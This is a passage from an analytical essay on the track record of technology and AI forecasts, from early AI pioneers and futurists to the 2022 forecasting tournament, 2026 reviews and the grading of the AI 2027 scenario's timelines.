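| When | within 30% of the forecast's length, early or late | in 2020 or at any time before |
| Hit rate | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | 76% |

Some of the gap comes from events that happened earlier than forecast, which Fye's team could count as misses and Kott and Perconti counted as hits. Fye's team found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. If the same was true of the long-range forecasts, and all of the 86% that missed did happen at some time, half of them happened early. Counting those as hits would raise the 14% to at most 57%, still well short of 76%.

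A bigger reason is probably that Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed. They chose this test because an army may not buy a working weapon until it needs one. Under their rule, Kurzweil's translating telephone would have counted as a hit for 2009, because the first apps were already on sale.

The choice of forecasts also raised the measured accuracy. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and some of those they kept were predictions that a technology would not arrive. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles and aircraft in 2020, while two others predicted that an aircraft would be able to destroy another aircraft with a laser. When forecasts conflict like this, at least one will usually be right. In another study they cite on mental health care, forecasters got 13 of 18 predictions right over thirty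 years, but half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen.

Armies also fund research into the weapons their planners expect, which makes military forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Kott and Perconti found that 72 of the 81 predictions, or 89%, had at least pointed to fields where research had advanced and was continuing. Such predictions are useful to someone who manages a research budget, but a field can stay promising for a long time without producing what people expected.

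Neither hit rate applies directly to the Singularity. Forecasts of AGI resemble the military forecasts because a single working system would show that AGI exists. The Singularity is a change in how people live, so a working system would not be enough to show that it had happened, and the lower figures are the better guide.

### Is the futurists' record "fine"?

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reported on a study he had commissioned from Arb Research, a small consultancy. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to test the common objection that people have always been hopeless at predicting the distant future.

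He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people for having guessed right. Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction for predictions about technology at least 30 years ahead, and scored each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky left the in-between cases out of his hit rates. The last column of the table gives the hit rates with all of those cases counted as failures.

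| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if those are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, though he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb's researchers rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people already believed. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers were mediocre as a group but not clueless. He argued that people should take today's AI forecasters more seriously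 because they put in far more work.

Dan Luu, a programmer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He took futurists from Wikipedia's list and graded their predictions as written, with no credit for being roughly right. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to get a score.

Luu thinks these people failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. They were also overconfident and rarely examined their mistakes. He contrasts them with forecasters who knew their subjects in detail: the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a platform like Windows. But Luu admits that he chose the successful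 forecasters from memory, which could easily have produced the contrast. Yegge was also mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

His main objections to Karnofsky's figures are that a near miss should count as a miss and that many of the predictions were too vague to score. For example, Arb's researchers gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov only asked questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, later used an AI model to rescore one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model's marks agreed with those of Arb's researchers on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher.

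Luu is right that 44% is too high. But his figures are low partly because he left out many easy predictions, such as predictions that an existing trend would get stronger. He also concedes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still have done significantly better than the futurists he scored, even with their near misses counted as failures. The two sets of scores are mostly for different people, so both can be roughly correct.

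A forecaster's hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. This takes good judgement, but as Luu notes, someone using this method can never foresee a big change until it is already very likely.

If forecasts of transformative AI are about as good as Asimov's, they have perhaps a 50% chance of being right, which Karnofsky thinks is plenty of reason to prepare. That is sensible, but a 50% chance is too low to justify saying "when, not if", which claims certainty.

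### Falling costs and changing habits

Forecasts about computers and information have been the most accurate in several studies. Fye's team found this, and so did Kott and Perconti, in whose study military predictions averaged 0.87 for sensing, communications and command systems but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributes his own result to trends already visible in 1967. Computing was steadily falling in price and becoming more capable, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what people would do with cheaper, more capable computers.

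Extending a trend line is also the most common statistical method of forecasting, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy and colleagues, 2013) tested several formulas for doing this on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. A version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

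A little statistics shows when such a method can give a good date. Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by an average of μ a year, with random variation of σ from one year to the next, and the forecaster has m years of data. Two errors build up over a forecast of τ years. Future shocks accumulate, which adds σ²τ to the variance. The forecaster has also measured the average rate of decline imperfectly, and that error grows with every year ahead, which adds σ²τ²/m. Dividing the combined error by μ converts it into years:

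typical error in the date ≈ (σ/μ) × √(τ + τ²/m).

For a forecast made 20 years ahead from 30 years of data, the typical error in years is about 5.8 times the ratio of the yearly variation in cost to the yearly fall. If the variation is half as large as the fall, the date will typically be wrong by about three years. If it is one and a half times as large, the typical error is nearly nine years. Fye's rule allows six years either way on such a forecast, so forecasts for the steady technology would pass about 96% of the time and those for the erratic one about half the time. This probably explains much of computing's good record, because its costs have fallen unusually fast and steadily.

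The formula assumes that the trend never changes, the same assumption that made von Foerster's forecast fail. The economist John Kay notes that anyone who had extrapolated from the progress of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than followed. Electronics was the one large field where the same method would have predicted too little. Long records of falling costs also survive mainly for technologies that succeeded, so tests like Nagy's may make the method look more reliable than it is.

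Forecasters can predict costs correctly and still misjudge what people will do. Dixon was roughly right about how fast phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. He also thought calls would become so cheap that companies would stop tracking them individually. Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery and department stores, which Kay says are technically feasible but unwanted.

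Forecasts about adoption and social effects are also harder to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which is easy to check and was within about 3%. He also cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that forecast true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

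Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work comes closest to avoiding these problems. Starting in the late 1980s, Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precise political and economic questions, some of them 25 years ahead, such as whether a given state would deploy a nuclear weapon. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. But the measured decline in accuracy over five years was smaller than such claims had led Muehlhauser to expect.

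In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Expert knowledge can therefore help over 25 years, at least on some subjects. But these subjects change slowly and the usual outcome is no change, whereas the Singularity would be a fast, radical change.

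### Late or never?

A missed date counts against the claim that the Singularity is inevitable only if the event never comes. The hit rates above cannot settle this, because they combine things that came late with things that never came at all. For Kahn and Wiener's list, let r be the share of the misses that eventually come true. Then the share of the whole list that ever comes true is

0.45 + 0.55 × r.

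For 90% of the list to come true eventually, 82% of the misses would have to come true late. For 95%, 91% of them would. So even if Kahn and Wiener had said only that these things would happen some day, their confidence would have been justified only if nearly all the misses were merely late.

Albright's scale had separate grades for "Not Yet" and "Oops", but "Not Yet" was only an opinion, formed around 2000, about what might still happen. The table shows where ten of the items stand in 2026: the four that the judges rated worst, five that Kay lists as not having happened, and reusable rockets.

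| Item on the 1967 list | Position in 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable boosters for economic space launches | SpaceX first reused an orbital booster in 2017, and now does so routinely | yes, 17 years late |
| Automated grocery and department stores | Amazon opened a shop without checkouts in 2018, but such shops are rare | partly |
| Inexpensive, reasonably effective missile defence | works against some missiles, but is expensive | partly |
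| Mining the oceans | ships recover diamonds off Namibia, but deep-sea metal mining is not an established industry | partly |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | hospitals cool some patients for a day or so, which is not true hibernation | partly |
| Human hibernation for months or years | nobody can do it | no |
| Some control of the weather | cloud seeding has small effects | no |
| Undersea colonies | a few people have lived in research stations for short periods | no |
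| Artificial moons to light the night | a Russian mirror briefly lit a moving spot in 1993 | no |
| Digging and mining with nuclear explosives | the Soviet Union set off over 100 such explosions, then stopped in 1988 | tried and abandoned |

Only one of the ten has clearly come true late, or five if partial cases count. If the same proportions held for all 55 misses, 50% to 73% of the whole list would have come true by now. Both figures are far below what Kahn and Wiener expected.

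But the sample is too small and biased to give a reliable rate. Nine of the ten items were included because someone had singled them out as failures, so a random selection from the 55 misses would probably contain more late arrivals. Several of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, one would change from "partly" to "no" if interceptors had to stop intercontinental missiles to count as "reasonably effective".

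Why these forecasts failed is more informative than how many failed. Long hibernation has not happened because nobody knows how to do it. Undersea colonies and artificial moons are closer to being possible, but few people want to live on the seabed, and street lamps are cheaper than mirrors in orbit. Nuclear digging partly worked, but it spread radioactive contamination and governments gave it up. So people sometimes have good reasons not to develop a feasible technology, even one that experts thought very likely. Advanced AI is unlikely to fail for lack of demand, since companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. It is more like the rockets, which had a large market if anyone could make them cheap enough.

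Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, because more of the predicted events happened when forecasters relied on experts than with any other method. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when. These findings give less support to the idea that the Singularity is inevitable than they seem to, because they only compare methods. Experts could be better than the alternatives at predicting whether something will occur and still be wrong often enough to rule out certainty.

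Their finding that forecast dates are too late as often as they are too early also needs care, because nobody can measure how late an event is until it happens. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be included in their timing figures if it came true in 1995, but would be missing if it came true in 2040. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the measured one.

Every attempt to count the forecasts that will never come true has the same problem. In 2010, a scorer would have had to list both cheap reusable boosters and undersea colonies as things that had not happened. By 2017, the boosters counted as late instead. As long as people are still around to build things, an item can move from "no" to "late" but not back, so each new scoring of an old list will tend to give the forecasters a better score. Even 59 years is too short to show which of Kahn and Wiener's remaining innovations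 will never come.

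## What AI researchers predicted from 1957 to 2012

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Nearly all of the earliest dates were much too soon, and people often cite them as a reason to distrust today's forecasts. But some of what those researchers predicted has since happened, decades late, and the sceptics of the time also made mistakes.

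### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the best-known early forecasts in a speech that Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
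3. Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

Their largest claim was that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems people apply their minds to, but they gave no year for it.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasoning. Computers could already solve well-structured problems, for which someone knows a reliable procedure. Most of an executive's problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, are ill-structured, and people solve them with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Simon and Newell thought programmers had learned to give computers heuristics too. They pointed to a program of their own that found proofs of theorems, another that learned to tell two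 letters apart, and others that played checkers fairly well or designed small electric motors. Simon admitted that such examples were "still very few".

But these were small problems, and the number of possibilities to search rises very quickly as a problem grows. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a game has 900 possible sequences of two moves and about 590 trillion of ten, so a heuristic that works for searching two moves ahead may be useless for searching ten.

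IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so that forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. Deep Blue won largely through speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that its specialised chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions per second. Many early researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

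The theorem took longer still. A lenient scorer might choose 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, 69 years after the speech, is undoubtedly important, though a very strict scorer could object that Riemann had already stated the hypothesis and the machine only had to prove it. Whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics one asks, and Simon already knew of a "competent judge" in 1957 who found a computer's compositions interesting. The fourth forecast failed, since psychologists still don't express most of their theories as computer programs.

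### Any work a man can do

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965) for it, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early AI forecasts, found the sentence in a work from 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

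In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. That reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people can keep it even in jobs that machines are able to do. Simon's claim about what machines could do was as sweeping as it sounds, and it is still false after 66 years. His list of jobs has proved much more accurate, because AI reached research mathematics before it could replace a builder or a nurse.

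Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he listed what machines could already do, including learning games and handling some ordinary language, and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, this was due in 1997. In 2026 his prediction is a fair description of mathematics and programming, but not of some other abilities, such as continual learning on the job.

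The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article was unreliable. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

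Simon and Minsky were also more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey, British and American computer scientists working in or near the field were asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. This rarely quoted forecast now looks a little early, but it is far better than any the famous optimists made.

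### Moravec's hardware dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and former student of McCarthy's, estimated how much computing the brain does and asked when computers would match it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained how his answer changed over the years.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, built with an Apollo-scale effort | about 1984 |
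| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

Moravec based the last estimate on the retina, which he understood well from his work on robot vision. A retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of that speed and argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

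Most of Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, although his target dates appear to have kept moving later. The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few trillion instructions per second, so the machine he had wanted by the late 1990s arrived on time, without the special effort he thought it needed. His forecast of 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 was also roughly met on schedule, by the mid-2020s, based on the same prices that put Kurzweil's curve about a hundredfold too high.

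The assumption that intelligence would come soon after the hardware proved wrong. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from 1978, Moravec thought human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". When the supercomputers arrived, nobody knew how to make one think, and he had already raised by a hundredfold his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. He became more cautious about the gap between hardware and intelligence, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots' brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, well after his date for the hardware.

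McCarthy saw the weakness at once, writing in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that there was no guarantee existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a thousand times the computing power Moravec wanted. He was right about the ideas of 1976. But he also thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, and nothing since has supported that. The systems that finally worked needed both new methods and enormous computing power, so each man had identified part of the problem.

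Like Moravec, I. J. Good moved his predicted date. By 1970, he had pushed it from 1978 to about 1994, give or take ten years.

### What Dreyfus got right

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation, which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes much of the report as astonishingly prescient for an outsider. Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success and grand claims followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. His reasons were that human language is ambiguous and depends on context for its meaning, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes they can't write down as rules.

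Programs then relied on rules that programmers had written by hand, and they could not solve these problems. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

Dreyfus went too far in his conclusion. He thought computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent ones, and that in the long run people would have to consider "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on ambiguous clues. Today's language models, which run on digital chips, have overcome the obstacles Dreyfus described and handle ambiguity and context well. They do so by learning from examples instead of following the kind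 of hand-written rules he criticised.

Whether Dreyfus's prediction failed depends on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks other passages in the report show he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s, and judges him largely right for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on AI progress in general, and that Dreyfus's later reinterpretations shouldn't count. They have the better case about his conclusion, but his diagnosis is still more impressive than anything his opponents offered at the time.

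Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was sceptical without making this mistake. In 1961 he said that tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer, one in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions" and only groups of them do. This describes a neural network well, although engineers have simulated such networks on ordinary digital hardware. He warned that the design might require very penetrating insights. In 1963 he added that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

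### A collection of 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known attempt to study these forecasts together. It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts about partial AI or superintelligence, since there were few of either and about the same number of each.

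The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They had expected this because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and someone who forecasts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out whether they were right.

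Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken, as they accept. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than a model or some other argument. Moravec, Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular forecast.

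AI Impacts also cleaned up the data by removing duplicates, survey results and some biased or irrelevant entries, and adding a few missing forecasts. This left 65 forecasts, and the median date stayed at 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* sorts the forecasters by field. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence. Armstrong calculated the first two columns of figures.

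| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Researchers who worked on general AI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimists. The last two medians come from only six forecasts each, so they could easily have been very different.

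Armstrong and Sotala made a second mistake when they compared 15 forecasts whose dates had passed with the full set. The two groups looked much alike, so they inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecasts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is no AI by the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Failed forecasts are therefore shorter than average even when nobody's habits have changed. So if the failed forecasts match the full set, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

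AI forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, although most were made within twenty years of each other. The six made before 1980 all had horizons shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. So the pioneers who published dates were probably unusually optimistic.

The old joke that AI has always been twenty years away has less support. The collection contains only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, and that most researchers had by then learned not to promise human-level AI. About 70% of the cleaned collection comes from three groups: the pioneers, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger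 interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting AI in "twenty years". Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will say in 1970 that it has even odds of arriving within twenty years, and will say the same in 1990 if it hasn't arrived. The 3.4% estimate may be wrong, but the moving date alone doesn't show that.

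### Just in time to live for ever?

A less flattering explanation is that forecasters want to be alive when AI arrives. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, compared the dates when people expected to copy their minds into computers with the years when they would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched, but she didn't keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. But only about half of the Singularity forecasts Kelly collected did so, even assuming that every forecaster lived to 100.

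Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. Of 55 forecasts, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the forecasts had been spread evenly over sixty years, 18% would have fallen within that 11-year window. AI Impacts tested whether younger forecasters predicted longer waits, as they would if people aimed for the end of their lives. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

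This is good evidence against the stronger idea but hardly any against Kelly's version, because anyone under sixty who says "twenty years" is probably predicting AI within their own lifetime, whatever they feel about death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the effect might be real for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save a forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

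### What the missed dates prove

The early record is a good reason to distrust precise dates, especially from enthusiasts who extrapolate from small demonstrations, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to correct them. The chess prediction took four times as long to come true as Simon and Newell expected, and the theorem prediction about seven times as long, if the Riemann hypothesis is the test. Applying the same multipliers to a 2010 forecast of AI by 2030 would have given 2090 or 2150, and both now look far too late. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of forecasts to show how unreliable such predictions are, but its median is only a year after Kurzweil's 2029, and that date no longer looks silly.

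Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason why even the experts' errors might be unpredictable. It is fairly easy to predict how long hard work on a known path will take, but not when someone will have an insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could say when it would be solved. If AI needed insights of that kind, even a careful forecaster in 1957 couldn't have narrowed down the date.

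The missed dates are much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI would ever come. All fifteen forecasts failed because nobody had built such a machine by 2012, so they count as one piece of evidence, not fifteen. As with Ana and Ben, how far that fact should lower anyone's estimate depends on how soon they had expected the machine. Someone who in 1957 gave it a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next 200 years, should have come down only to 42% by 2012. The number of other people's failed forecasts matters only as a reason to distrust their arguments.

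By 2012, Simon and Newell's forecasts about a mathematical theorem and about psychology were both 45 years overdue. The theorem forecast came true within the next 14 years, but the psychology forecast still has not. Since both had missed the same deadline, people needed to know something about mathematics, psychology and computers to predict which would come true.

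## AI forecasts since 2022, and who was closest

Simon, Newell and the other pioneers mostly gave dates that were far too early. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public all expected less from AI over the next one to three years than it achieved. But people who expected fast change in robots, self-driving cars and jobs were often wrong.

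### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds.

Only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers when the institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

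| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, so both groups were badly wrong, and the superforecasters were worse. If the four results had been independent, together they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio overstates the difference, because all four results depended on the same improvement in language models. For the Olympiad alone, the ratio is less than four.

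Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, though the superforecasters were closer. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to have expected slow change everywhere, which helped them with carbon capture but hurt them with AI. Slow change is usually a good assumption. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that move slowly.

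On one question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. If Kurzweil's date of 2029 is right, both groups will be far off again.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is on the panel, compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

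| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
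| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts of test scores were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster's error was larger than the table suggests. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been adding percentage points to scores when he should have been multiplying them. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, since both double the number of problems solved.

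Scoring forecasts this early is biased toward finding them too low. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proved too low, but not too high. Todd admits that his guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may turn out to be too high. That bias can't explain the misses on mathematics, though, where AI reached the predicted milestone more than three years early, even though the forecast was bolder than average.

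The biggest surprise concerned the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives figures of 81% for the most optimistic quarter of the experts and 30% for the least optimistic quarter.

A 60% forecast for 2040 is not wrong just because the event came in 2026. But if the chance was the same each year, the forecast implied about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7% and calls this "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

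### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a story, with numerical estimates, about a fictional company. It follows the company month by month as AI takes over the company's programming and then, by the end of 2027, becomes superintelligent. The story described the outcome its authors thought most likely, although their median dates were later.

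In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

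The forecasters then extended the rest of the timeline to match. The scenario's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, takes up all of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This is a sensible way to use a detailed scenario, but it assumes that the later steps, which nobody has seen yet, will be late by the same proportion as the early ones.

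Progress has since sped up. Todd puts the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's fictional company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by then Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders says company valuations, which had been well behind, are now about on track. In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's rough estimate for Anthropic (see "Vinge and the argument that smarter machines will build smarter machines").

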